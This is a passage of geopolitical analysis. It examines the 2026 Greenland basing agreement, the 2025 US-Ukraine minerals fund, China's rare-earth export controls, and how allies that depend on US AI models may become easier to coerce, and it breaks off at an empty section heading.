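In January 2025, shortly before his second term began, Trump declined to rule out military or economic force to take Greenland. Denmark kept cooperating with the United States on defence. That June its parliament voted 94 to 11 to allow American bases in Denmark itself, though The Irish Times' *Denmark greenlights US military bases on Danish soil* (2025) reports that the foreign minister reserved the right to end the arrangement if the United States tried to annex any of Greenland. Denmark also increased its Arctic spending, and High North News' *Denmark to Strengthen Arctic Defense by DKK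 27,4 Billion* describes the second of two packages totalling 42 billion kroner, or more than $6 billion.

None of this changed Trump's demand. On 14 January 2026 the Danish and Greenlandic foreign ministers held talks in Washington, which produced only a working group. Fortune's *Denmark and Greenland agree to form working group* (2026) quotes Trump as calling anything less than American possession of the island "unacceptable". On 17 January he threatened eight European countries with a 10% tariff from 1 February unless the United States got Greenland.

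Trump retreated within a week. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, he ruled out force but still insisted on ownership. "Who the hell wants to defend a license agreement or a lease?" he asked, according to The New York Times' *Trump’s Greenland deal with NATO said to involve small pockets of land* (2026). Later that day he met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, then withdrew the tariff threat and announced a framework for a deal, according to AFP's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026).

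The framework left the question of ownership open. Early reports suggested that the United States might own small areas around its bases, as Britain does in Cyprus. Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) explains that Britain kept two areas, about 3% of the island, when Cyprus became independent in 1960. A source who knew about the Davos talks told AFP that nobody there had discussed such ownership. But according to BBC sources cited by High North News, American officials did at some point seek three bases in southern Greenland and suggest making them American territory. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, replied that his country would not give away "a stamp of our territory".

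The three governments signed an agreement in New York on 22 September. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to 0, with seven abstentions (Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov, 2026, *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and U.S*), and Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 to 0. CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers* reports that the agreement takes effect once the United States receives a diplomatic note confirming these steps. It does not need a vote in the US Senate.

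### What the United States had and what it gained

The United States already had most of the military rights it wanted. A 1951 agreement let it set up bases ("defence areas") wherever it and Denmark agreed that NATO's plans required them. It later closed all but one, Thule in the northwest, which is now called Pituffik Space Base and has a radar for detecting missiles crossing the Arctic. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States of America and Denmark* (2004) contains an amendment that obliges the United States to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026) reports that in January American officials wanted to remove all such limits.

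The 2026 agreement adds to these earlier ones and does not replace them.

| Subject | Under the 1951 and 2004 agreements | Under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing base | Pituffik, with consultation before significant changes | The United States may modernise and expand Pituffik |
| New bases | Only where both governments agreed | Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, on details the parties still have to agree; others after consultation |
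| Access and overflight | Free movement between bases; aircraft could fly over and land anywhere | The same, plus access under water |
| Duration | As long as the NATO treaty | No end date, and changes only by mutual consent |
| Forces from outside NATO | Denmark decided | No installations or lasting presence unless the parties agree |
| Sensitive investment | Denmark and Greenland decided | Limits on investors from outside NATO, its partners and the EU, unless the parties agree |
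| Independent Greenland | No provision | It must belong to NATO and take over the agreement |

The United States built the base at Narsarsuaq, in southern Greenland, during the Second World War, and the *Technical Schedule* to the 1951 agreement listed it among the original defence areas. It has a long runway and access to deep water, according to Entrevue's *Groenland : Washington obtient le droit d’y construire deux nouvelles bases militaires*. Mestersvig, on the east coast, is a remote outpost used by a Danish dog-sled patrol. Only about 120 people lived at Narsarsuaq in 2020, so neither base should displace many Greenlanders.

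The agreement changed American access less than it changed the bases. American aircraft could already land anywhere in Greenland, though in 2004 the United States agreed to consult before planned landings away from airports. The right to operate under water is new and will presumably help the United States track Russian submarines. ABC Color's *Los pilares del acuerdo de defensa firmado entre EE.UU., Dinamarca y Groenlandia* (2026) lists two smaller gains. Denmark and Greenland must consider American requests for unmanned installations outside the bases, and nobody may use land near a base in a way that threatens its security.

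The lack of an end date matters because a base that the host cannot close gives a foreign military much of what it would get from owning the land. Under the old arrangement, Denmark could have ended American basing rights by leaving NATO, which requires a year's notice. That was always unlikely, but ending those rights now requires American consent. The United States left Subic Bay in the Philippines in 1992, after its basing agreement expired and the Philippine Senate rejected a new one. But it is still at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, under a lease that ends only if both governments agree or the Americans leave, although Cuba's government has wanted them out for more than sixty years.

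Independence was the most likely way for Greenland to escape the old agreement. A 2009 law gives Greenlanders a path to independence, and a new state could have renegotiated the bases and perhaps charged rent for them. Denmark and Greenland have now promised that an independent Greenland will honour the agreement and stay in NATO, or apply to join if necessary. They cannot fully guarantee this, because NATO admits new members only by unanimous vote and a future government might argue that a promise made before independence does not bind it.

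The limits on investment give the United States a say in who develops Greenland's resources. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* counts resource extraction and critical infrastructure among the sensitive sectors. If a Chinese company's takeover of an important mine might threaten national security, it could therefore go ahead only if all three governments agreed that it was safe. The German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale* notes that Greenland had already proposed a law to screen foreign investment in October 2025. Greenland still does the screening under the agreement, but it can no longer make an exception by itself.

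In return, the United States must give contracts for building and servicing the bases to Greenlandic firms "to the maximum extent possible". Fakti's *Greenland ratifies security agreement with the United States* reports that Naleraq, a pro-independence opposition party, questioned how much Greenland would gain economically.

### "Permanent control"

Trump announced that the agreement gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs" in Greenland. Frederiksen said it strengthened security in the Arctic and the North Atlantic while reaffirming Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to decide their own future. The Indian Express' *Trump says US has ‘permanent control’ over Greenland security* (2026) compared the two descriptions before the agreement's text was public and judged that Trump's might overstate the change.

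The agreement's text supports Trump's claim of "permanent" but not his claim of "control". It allows military access "to the extent necessary" to defend Greenland, the NATO area and the American continent. Denmark keeps sovereignty over the whole island, including the land under the bases. The agreement does not grant "all other needs", and Greenland's government still runs schools and issues mining licences.

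Trump also told the United Nations that no adversary could make sensitive investments in Greenland "without our express written approval", as Mint's *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement* reports. This is close to the agreement's text, except that Denmark and Greenland must also approve, so the United States can block an exception but cannot grant one alone.

He did not get mining rights, although in January he had named access to critical minerals as one of his aims. The agreement does not deal with American mining interests, according to The Korea Times' *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?* (2026). The agreement's preamble mentions cooperation on minerals only in passing. An American company that wants to mine in Greenland still has to apply to the government in Nuuk.

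The wording on further bases is less clear. The United States "may establish additional defense areas", but whoever wants a new base must submit a proposal with its location, size and purpose, and the parties then decide "implementation details based on mutual agreement". If they have not agreed within 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. An American lawyer could argue that Denmark has already consented to more bases and may only discuss the details. But the text provides no way to settle a disagreement between ministers, so the United States would have no agreed procedure for building over a Danish or Greenlandic objection.

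The value of this veto depends on how the United States responds to its use. If Denmark refused a third new base, it might face the same threats as in January 2026. *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky* (Barsoe and Jeppesen, 2026) describes relief among Greenlanders, but its headline suggests that many still consider the matter unsettled.

### Why Trump stopped threatening

Bases met most of the military need. Trump wanted Greenland for Golden Dome, his planned missile-defence system, and to keep Russia and China out. Radars and interceptors can operate in Greenland while it remains Danish, and the limits on foreign forces and investors address the concern about Russia and China.

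That explains why a compromise was possible, but not why it came when it did. Trump could have had more bases without a quarrel all along, even while he was asking for ownership. The European Conservative reports that the head of US Northern Command, which defends North America, called Denmark and Greenland "very cooperative" about new defence areas under the existing agreement. Something else must have made Trump give up force and tariffs in January, and ownership by September.

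The prospect of European retaliation best fits the timing of Trump's decision to drop his tariff threat. The EU had already prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, more than a quarter of what it buys from the United States in a year. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to go further, using a law that lets the EU restrict American companies' access to its market. American share prices fell by about 2% on 20 January, the first trading day after the threat, and Trump withdrew the threat the next day. The timing doesn't prove that he did so because of European retaliation, and he gave the framework deal as his reason.

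NATO gave Trump a reason to avoid force. That month he acknowledged to the New York Times that he might have to choose between Greenland and the alliance. The United States uses its allies' territory to fly missions over Europe and the Middle East, and relies on a British radar to help detect missiles. If it had seized Greenland, it would have risked losing access to sites more important to it than Narsarsuaq.

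Denmark and several allies also made a quick seizure harder by sending soldiers to Greenland in January. Officially, the soldiers were there to prepare for Russian activity. Outside analysts, and later sources in the Danish government, said they were a tripwire, a force too small to win but large enough to turn a bloodless landing into a fight with several countries at once. With them in place, Greenland no longer resembled the ungarrisoned places in Altman's count of land grabs.

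Most Americans did not want the island either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 17% approved of trying to acquire it and 4% thought taking it by force was a good idea. Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced a bill to bar funding for seizing an ally's territory. *Trump's on-again/off-again threats to seize Greenland* (2026) excerpts a review for the website Just Security in which several former military lawyers argued that American law gave the president no authority to occupy Greenland without Danish consent or a Security Council resolution. They added that such an attack would amount to leaving NATO, which a federal statute forbids the president to do on his own.

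The law alone was probably a weak restraint, because the raid on Venezuela went ahead even though Congress had not authorised that either. The two cases differed more in politics than in law. Maduro had few friends in Washington and faced an American indictment, whereas Denmark had sent soldiers to fight beside Americans in Afghanistan.

Trump faced all these pressures within about two weeks, so nobody outside his administration can say how much each one mattered. There is better evidence that retaliation led him to drop the tariffs than there is for any single explanation of why he ruled out force.

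### Why he did not get ownership

Without force or tariffs, Trump needed Greenlanders to agree to a transfer. In a January 2025 poll, 85% opposed leaving Denmark to join the United States and 6% were in favour. A year later thousands protested in Nuuk, probably the largest demonstration in Greenland's history. Even a Danish government willing to sell could not have ignored their opposition, because Danish law recognises Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination.

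Reuters reported in January 2026 that American officials had discussed buying Greenlanders' consent with payments of between $10,000 and $100,000 per person. At the higher figure, the payments would have totalled $5.7 billion, less than 1% of a year's American defence spending, so the United States could have afforded them. Nielsen and other party leaders answered that Greenlanders did not want to be Americans.

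Denmark and Greenland's refusal to cede sovereignty worked because other pressures had already pushed the United States into negotiating; it would have done little to stop an invasion. In January, the Atlantic Council's *Resolving the Greenland challenge through shared responsibility* described even British-style sovereign bases as unlikely to be accepted by Denmark or Greenland, and neither accepted them. American negotiators could either hold out indefinitely for ownership or take a permanent right to use the land, which was worth almost as much for missile defence.

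Both sides could then claim success. DNA India's *US hails Greenland's approval of security pact as 'massive win' for NATO* quotes the State Department's spokesman using that phrase, while Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Egede, said his people had stood firm on their principles. Fearon's point that territory is hard to divide applies less to a dispute like this, because the parties divided the rights instead of the land. The United States got the use of a few sites, and Denmark kept title to all of them.

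It is harder to tell what the threats achieved. The German Marshall Fund expected American gains from any broader deal to be hard to discern, since Denmark and Greenland already had similar policies. This was roughly right about the bases, but less accurate about the lack of an end date, the American say over investment and the promise that binds an independent Greenland. Denmark would have had little reason to offer those terms without pressure. The threats also did lasting damage by leading allies to plan for defending territory against the United States. Because Trump had ruled out force eight months before the signing, Denmark would struggle to argue later that the agreement is void as a coerced treaty.

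### If the stronger state had not needed its allies

Several of these restraints existed only because the United States still needed Europe. Tariffs hurt a country that wants to sell to the countries imposing them, but a fast-growing automated economy could bear losing the European market, if Davidson is right about breaks in trade. Access to allied bases would also be worth less to a state with much better satellites and longer-range aircraft, though some sensors would still have to be near what they monitor. A tripwire of a few hundred European soldiers in Greenland likewise deters only if the countries that sent them can respond in a way the attacker wants to avoid.

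Opposition at home depended on allies less directly, but much of it came from people who thought the alliance was worth keeping. If NATO no longer made Americans safer, fewer senators might object to losing it. Senators would also matter less in Davidson's scenario, in which a small group rules through obedient AI. Some voters would presumably still object to conquering a peaceful democracy even if they did not need its help, and a dominant state that remained a democracy would have to take them into account.

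Greenlanders' refusal did not depend on the alliance either, but it might depend on the price. A country whose economy had grown twelvefold could offer each Greenlander $1.2 million as easily as it could offer $100,000 today, and nobody knows how many would still refuse. Such a sale would be voluntary if the buyer had really given up other ways of getting Greenland, but Greenlanders who remembered January 2026 might doubt that it had.

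A dominant state that wanted only to watch for missiles or keep rivals away might remain satisfied with bases, since it would gain little by also governing Greenland's 57,000 people. A state that had run short of ore or space for industry would need more than bases, and would have to either ask Greenland for mining licences, which the United States did not obtain in 2026, or take the land.

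## Ukraine's minerals and China's rare earths, 2025: withholding supplies as a lever

The United States threatened Denmark with tariffs. The year before, it had a more direct hold over Ukraine, which was fighting Russia with American weapons and intelligence and an American company's satellite internet. Washington wanted a share of Ukraine's minerals, and in March 2025 it briefly stopped supplying arms and intelligence. A month later China used the same kind of lever on the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and jet engines. AI systems played no known part in either dispute, although AI chips came up in the bargaining between Washington and Beijing.

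### From $500 billion to a shared fund

The idea of linking minerals to support came from Kyiv. In autumn 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky proposed opening Ukraine's deposits to investors from allied countries, hoping to strengthen his position before any talks with Russia. Trump liked the idea but demanded $500 billion worth of minerals as repayment for past aid.

Meduza (2025), citing the Telegraph, describes an American draft of 7 February that would have given the United States half of Ukraine's current income from resource extraction and half the value of new licences. The United States would also have held a lien on this income, a right to collect before anyone else. The New York Times put Ukraine's 2024 revenue from natural resources at $1.1 billion. If Ukraine had paid half of that each year, it would have needed about 900 years to pay $500 billion.

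Zelensky refused. A later February draft dropped the demand for direct ownership but would have sent half of Ukraine's resource revenue through a fund under American control, according to Euromaidan Press' *100% U.S. financial control* (2025). Ukraine then accepted a milder version in principle, but Trump berated Zelensky in front of the cameras at the White House on 28 February, and the two sides did not sign it.

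The harshest financial terms came a month later. The Edge Malaysia's *Ukraine says mineral deal not final; summary shows US demands more income* reports that Ukraine would have had to pay all its resource income into a fund, and the United States would have kept the fund's profits until it had recovered its wartime aid with 4% annual interest. European Pravda's *Trump’s mineral deal demands Ukraine to repay all US aid with interest* (2025) gives an estimate of $123 billion for that aid. First-year interest would have been $4.9 billion, more than four times Ukraine's resource revenue in 2024, though the draft also covered private companies' income. Washington also wanted the first chance to invest in new roads, ports and mines. This could amount to a veto over Ukraine's other allies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Control Ukraine Investment, Squeezing Out Europe* (2025).

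| | Draft of 7 February | Draft of late March | Agreement of 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ukraine pays in | Half of current resource income and half the value of new licences | All resource income, state and private | Half of the state's income from new projects |
| Past American aid | Ukraine owes $500 billion | Ukraine repays it with 4% interest | Ukraine owes nothing |
| Who runs the fund | Mostly the United States | Three Americans and two Ukrainians | Both countries, as equal partners |
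| Minerals for export | The United States has first refusal | The United States has first rights to buy | The United States may negotiate to buy at market prices |
| Security guarantee | None | None | None |

### What the March pause achieved

Trump suspended military aid on 3 March, three days after the quarrel in the White House, and stopped sharing intelligence soon afterwards. Madhani, Miller and Mascaro (2025), in *Trump pauses U.S. military aid to Ukraine as he pressures Zelensky*, described the aim as a quick end to the war. American officials also wanted Zelensky to apologise publicly, show that he was ready to negotiate and sign the minerals deal, according to Axios' *Zelensky expresses regret for Oval Office spat with Trump* (2025). A day after the suspension, Zelensky called the quarrel regrettable and offered to sign the deal at any time.

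On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to lift the pause immediately. The two presidents also agreed to conclude a minerals deal as soon as possible, according to the joint statement (The Star, *Text of US-Ukraine statement paving way for resumption of aid, intelligence sharing*, 2025).

The negotiators may have used another threat before the pause. Shalal and Roulette's *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals* cites three unnamed sources who said American officials had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's army relies on to fly drones. One said the Americans had warned of an imminent shutoff if there was no deal. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns Starlink, called the report false but offered no evidence, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk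 denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. Nobody has published proof of the threat either. Ukraine had reason to worry either way, because Musk had curtailed the service at least once in 2022 and no rival could easily replace it. The European operator Eutelsat had about 600 satellites in low orbit, compared with about 7,000 for Starlink, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reuters: Telecoms company Eutelsat in talks with EU* (2025).

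The pause got Ukraine to accept a ceasefire proposal within eight days, but it achieved less on minerals. Zelensky had been willing to sign some kind of minerals deal before the pause began, and the extreme terms of late March did not last. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Washington lowers Ukraine aid estimate as minerals deal talks continue* (2025) reports that in mid-April Washington still insisted that past aid was a debt. Washington gave up that position within two weeks.

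One reason may be that American weapons also protected the minerals. Russia already occupied the land containing two of Ukraine's four lithium reserves, according to CSIS's *What to Know About the Signed U.S.-Ukraine Minerals Deal*. A long pause in supplies might have let Russia take more of the deposits, leaving the United States with a contract for minerals that Russia controlled. A threat to cut off an army in the middle of a war is hard to use for a modest commercial gain when carrying it out could lose the minerals in dispute.

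### What Ukraine gave up

Ukraine kept ownership of its resources and the right to decide where anyone may mine. Existing oil and gas producers pay nothing into the fund. The deal covers 55 minerals as well as oil and gas. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it also includes existing licences whose holders had not yet started production.

The fund receives half of the state's income from a new mine, which is much less than half of what the mine earns. If a mine sold $200 million of ore a year and paid a 5% royalty, the state would collect $10 million and the fund would get $5 million. The fund cannot distribute profits for its first ten years. After that, each partner recovers its new contributions before the two split the rest equally. Chambers, a legal publisher, explains that the United States can count new military aid as such a contribution. If it supplied $1 billion of weapons,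 Ukraine put in no new money, and the fund later paid out $2 billion, the United States would receive the first billion and half of the second, leaving Ukraine with $500 million.

Ukraine also accepted limits on its future governments. The agreement, reproduced in The Kyiv Independent's *The full text of the US, Ukraine minerals agreement*, has no end date and lapses only if both sides agree. It overrides any Ukrainian law that conflicts with it, and the fund pays no Ukrainian tax. New licences must let the American partner negotiate to buy the output. For six months the producer may not offer other buyers materially better terms, according to CMS's *Ukraine continues to align subsoil use terms with US-Ukraine investment cooperation*. As in Greenland, the United States gained lasting rights over something that still belonged to the other country.

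These rights have produced few minerals so far. Each government put in $75 million to start the fund, according to h.ua's *URIF схвалив найбільший пакет інвестицій* (2026). The fund made its first investment in March 2026 and approved its first minerals deal that October, a joint platform with the Ukrainian company BGV for early-stage projects in rare earths, beryllium and zirconium. The deal is for up to $30 million, and Interfax-Ukraine's *URIF та BGV створюють спільну інвестплатформу для розвитку в Україні проєктів* reports that no project gets money automatically. According to CSIS, a mine and separation plant usually cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so $30 million would pay for at most 6% of one. The Kyiv Independent's *US-Ukrainian fund unveils first critical minerals deal* reports that most of the roughly $70 million the fund approved that day went to energy projects.

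### China's export licences

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The elements were samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets stay magnetic at high temperatures, so manufacturers add them to the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Yttrium goes into the coatings that protect jet engines from heat. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

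Officials at first approved so few applications that the rule worked like a ban. Chinese customs data show that magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Lacking a few cheap magnets could keep a carmaker from finishing a car. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May, Suzuki stopped building its Swift in Japan, and by early June several European parts makers had shut production lines.

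In May the United States and China agreed to cut their tariffs on each other, but Washington complained that the magnets still weren't arriving. It stopped sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China. After talks in London in June, China issued more licences and the United States lifted these restrictions. In July Washington also let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip to China. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the magnet deal.

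A larger confrontation followed in late September, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more elements: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, and planned to review shipments for advanced chips and military AI case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the ownership rule and its new port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans.

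Rare earths were one reason for the American concessions, but importers also wanted lower tariffs and farmers wanted their Chinese customers back. The ownership rule is the clearest sign of Chinese leverage, because Washington had presented it as a matter of national security but suspended it about six weeks after introducing it.

The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November 2026, the day before the pause was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. China later extended until 27 January a separate pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser points out that licensing requirements remain, as does a ban on exports to the American military.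 The April controls on seven rare earths stayed in force throughout. By extending the pauses only two months at a time, China keeps the threat of renewed restrictions close while the two sides negotiate. In late November, Washington gave it a new grievance by announcing plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

### Hubs in economic networks

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why such levers exist in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Networks for money, data and goods tend to form around a few hubs, because connecting where many others already do is cheaper or more useful. A state with legal power over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, after strong American pressure, the EU ordered SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries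 payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks.

China's refineries are a hub of this kind. The country's licensing system also gave it a way to monitor foreign industry. Companies complained that officials wanted details of their products and customers. Farrell and Newman argue that a state that owns a hub also needs the laws and agencies to exploit it. China had many of these by 2025, including a 2020 export-control law that borrowed from American practice.

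Withholding a supply gives buyers a reason to find other sources. In 2010 China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing captain. Japan then helped to finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and over most of a decade cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, which still left it heavily dependent on China.

### A rule for measuring leverage

Japan's experience suggests a simple rule:

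leverage ≈ loss per month × months needed to find a substitute

Gallium, which manufacturers use in radar and other electronics, is a good example. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete halt to Chinese gallium exports could reduce American output by $3.1 billion. If that is a year's loss, it comes to about $260 million a month. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. In October 2025 the American and Australian governments backed a gallium plant in Western Australia, which was due to start producing by the end of 2026, or 24 months after the ban. It should eventually make 100 tonnes a year, about five times as much gallium metal as American industry uses.

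| Source of a substitute | Months of loss | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The Australian plant | 24 | $6.2 billion |
| The same plant, with a year's supply in storage | 12 | $3.1 billion |
| A new mine, at the global average of 18 years | 216 | $56 billion |

Producers extract gallium while refining aluminium ore, so it does not need its own mine. The last row shows how much more leverage China would have if gallium did need its own mine.

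Considering only money, the United States should have been willing to make concessions worth up to $6.2 billion to avoid the ban. Chinese sellers would have lost about $10 million a year, the value of twenty tonnes at roughly $500 a kilogram, so the ban would have cost the United States about 300 times as much as it cost them. That makes withholding a minor metal a better way to put pressure on another state than withholding a major export such as oil, which would also cost the seller a lot of income.

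The real leverage was probably smaller, because traders moved some of the banned metals through other countries and factories had stocks. But a figure for lost output does not measure what a shortage of radars would mean in a war. The rule also leaves out retaliation. China lost little by withholding gallium, but it stood to lose much more if the United States responded with tariffs or stopped selling it chips.

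Ukraine lost soldiers and territory because of the March pause, and it was years away from replacing American satellite intelligence. By this measure, Washington's leverage far exceeded anything Ukraine's mines could earn. This is consistent with how quickly Zelensky offered to sign, but it does not explain why the terms then improved. That depended on what the United States itself would lose by letting Ukraine fail.

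### Faster research and slow mines

Advanced AI could shorten the search for a substitute for rare earths. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a rare-earth-free magnet that it had designed with AI in three months. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its software had found 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of that list and found little evidence of materials that were both new and useful.

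Even a country that knows how to make rare-earth magnets needs factories, which take years to build. Engineers have known how to make these magnets since the 1980s, but when the American producer MP Materials got Pentagon backing in July 2025 for a large magnet plant, it expected to open the plant in 2028. AI might help more with refining, because China has banned exports of its rare-earth processing technology. A system that could work out the same methods would remove one obstacle for a new producer.

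Mines take the longest. Large mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took an average of 16.9 years, according to the International Energy Agency: 12.5 for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 for planning construction and 2.6 for construction. If AI cut the first stage to a quarter of its length and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 7.5 years, and the supplier's leverage would fall by a little more than half. Robots might also shorten construction. Permits depend on officials, courts and local opposition, though a government in an emergency can override some of these.

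AI would also raise the monthly loss from a shortage. In an economy that doubled every year, a missing metal would hold up twice as much production after twelve months as at the start. If this loss doubled but engineers found a substitute in half the time, the supplier would have as much leverage as before. Faster research therefore weakens suppliers only if it shortens the shortage by a larger factor than growth raises the monthly loss.

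A dominant state would have good reason to secure its mineral supply early, through stockpiles, contracts or control of the mines. Until then, even a much weaker supplier could hurt it badly. But the supplier would have to survive the response, which might be an invasion or the loss of something it needed, such as chips or access to frontier AI. In 2025 the United States could not realistically seize refineries inside a nuclear-armed China, but a small country with the same refineries would have had much less protection.

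## Allies that depend on another country's superintelligence

In 2025 Ukraine relied on American weapons, and carmakers relied on Chinese magnets. AI could become a supply that one country withholds from others, and America's allies would be among the most exposed. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained why in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours about middle powers, states such as Germany or Japan that have substantial economies but cannot match the United States or China in AI. In his scenario, these states grow richer but lose the ability to refuse demands for land, bases or resources. There is no public sign that Washington has used access to AI models to get any of these.

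### Richer but easier to coerce

Leicht thinks a lead of a few months in AI currently matters mainly in cybersecurity. If an American system finds a better material four months before a European one does, but a factory needs 24 months to bring a product to market, the lead hardly matters. It would matter more if automated factories could quickly build a design, test it and try again, because the leader would begin every round with a better product. The leader could also patent inventions first.

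He expects the lead to grow because American companies have more computing power, reinvest their revenue and use their best models to build the next ones, while limiting what competitors can do with those models. Freely available models were about four months behind when he spoke. Their developers learn partly by watching what the leading models can do and partly through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Both become harder when companies restrict access.

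Allies would then have to buy American AI and goods that only American AI could produce. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that this didn't sound catastrophic, since Europeans would be getting better and cheaper products. Leicht agreed that they might do well economically, but said the United States could hurt them much more by cutting them off than they could hurt it in return.

Suppose an ally produces 10, the United States produces 30, and each would lose 1 if trade between them stopped. The ally would lose 10% of its output and the United States about 3%. Some years later the ally produces 30, half of which depends on American AI, while the United States produces 3,000 and would lose 30 if trade stopped. The ally is now three times as rich, but it would lose 50% of its output and the United States only 1%.

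At that point, Leicht says, an ally could do little if the United States decided that it wanted more land, a natural resource or "a military base on the way to somewhere else". He doubts that European countries would still be meaningfully sovereign. International law would not help them much, since the rule against coerced treaties does not cover economic pressure. Leicht explains why allies could not refuse such demands, but he does not show that the United States would make them, and he qualifies his examples with "maybe".

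### Restrictions on the strongest models

Until 2026 almost anyone who paid could use the best AI models. That April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected companies. Leicht recalls in *Cut Off* that officials in allied capitals found only US-based corporations on the list of partners. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model.

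On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not a US person. NewsTimes' *No Longer a Fable, Not a Myth Either* (2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials gave oral evidence that users could get around Fable's safeguards fairly easily, but no detailed written reasons. Anthropic complied, and a week later Leicht noted that nobody, including American customers, had access to Fable.

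Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, attributes the order to worries about cybersecurity at home and thinks the government did not seriously consider its effect on allies. Reed mentioned a Wired report that the order was partly a reaction to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials suspected of links to China. The episode showed how quickly a single order could cut allies off, but neither explanation makes it coercion, because Washington asked the allies for nothing.

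Leicht expects access to remain scarce even without such orders. A software company can serve another customer at almost no cost, but every additional user of an AI model takes up chips, and the leading companies don't have enough of them. A foreign government therefore gains little influence by offering to buy. He thinks that once American officials help decide who gets a model, they will eventually trade access for concessions on other matters, as they did with intelligence for Ukraine.

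### The Vassal's Wager

One response is to stay close to whichever superpower seems likely to win a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The paper assumes that the superpowers do race and that no international agreement stops them. An ally then comes out well only if its patron wins, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI and afterwards respects the ally's sovereignty. The ally has little influence over any of this.

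The table multiplies some invented probabilities. Each one assumes that the conditions above it have already held.

| Condition | Pessimist | Middle view | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patron gets there first | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| No major war breaks out | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| The patron keeps control of its AI | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| It respects the ally's sovereignty | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| All four | 11% | 27% | 58% |

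Even the optimist, who thinks each condition likely, gives the ally only slightly better than an even chance. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. If the patron in the middle column cut corners on safety, its chance of winning might rise to 70% while its chance of keeping control fell to 65%, and the ally's overall chance would drop to 25%.

A low total doesn't make the alliance a mistake, because a neutral country would face the same dangers from war and uncontrolled AI. In the middle column the world escapes both with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Suppose that a victorious rival would respect the sovereignty of the patron's ally with a probability of 20%, and that either winner would respect a neutral country's with a probability of 40%. The chances of coming out well are then

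ally: 0.64 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 32%

neutral: 0.64 × 0.4 ≈ 26%

With these numbers, joining a superpower is the better choice whenever its chance of winning is above 40%. Joining can therefore be a country's best option even when the superpower is more likely to lose than win.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori and colleagues, proposes a coalition that would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside it and punish dangerous research with measures up to full economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the output condition, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries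 to join. Amadori and colleagues concede that even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that thought total victory was close.

### Six ways to keep some leverage

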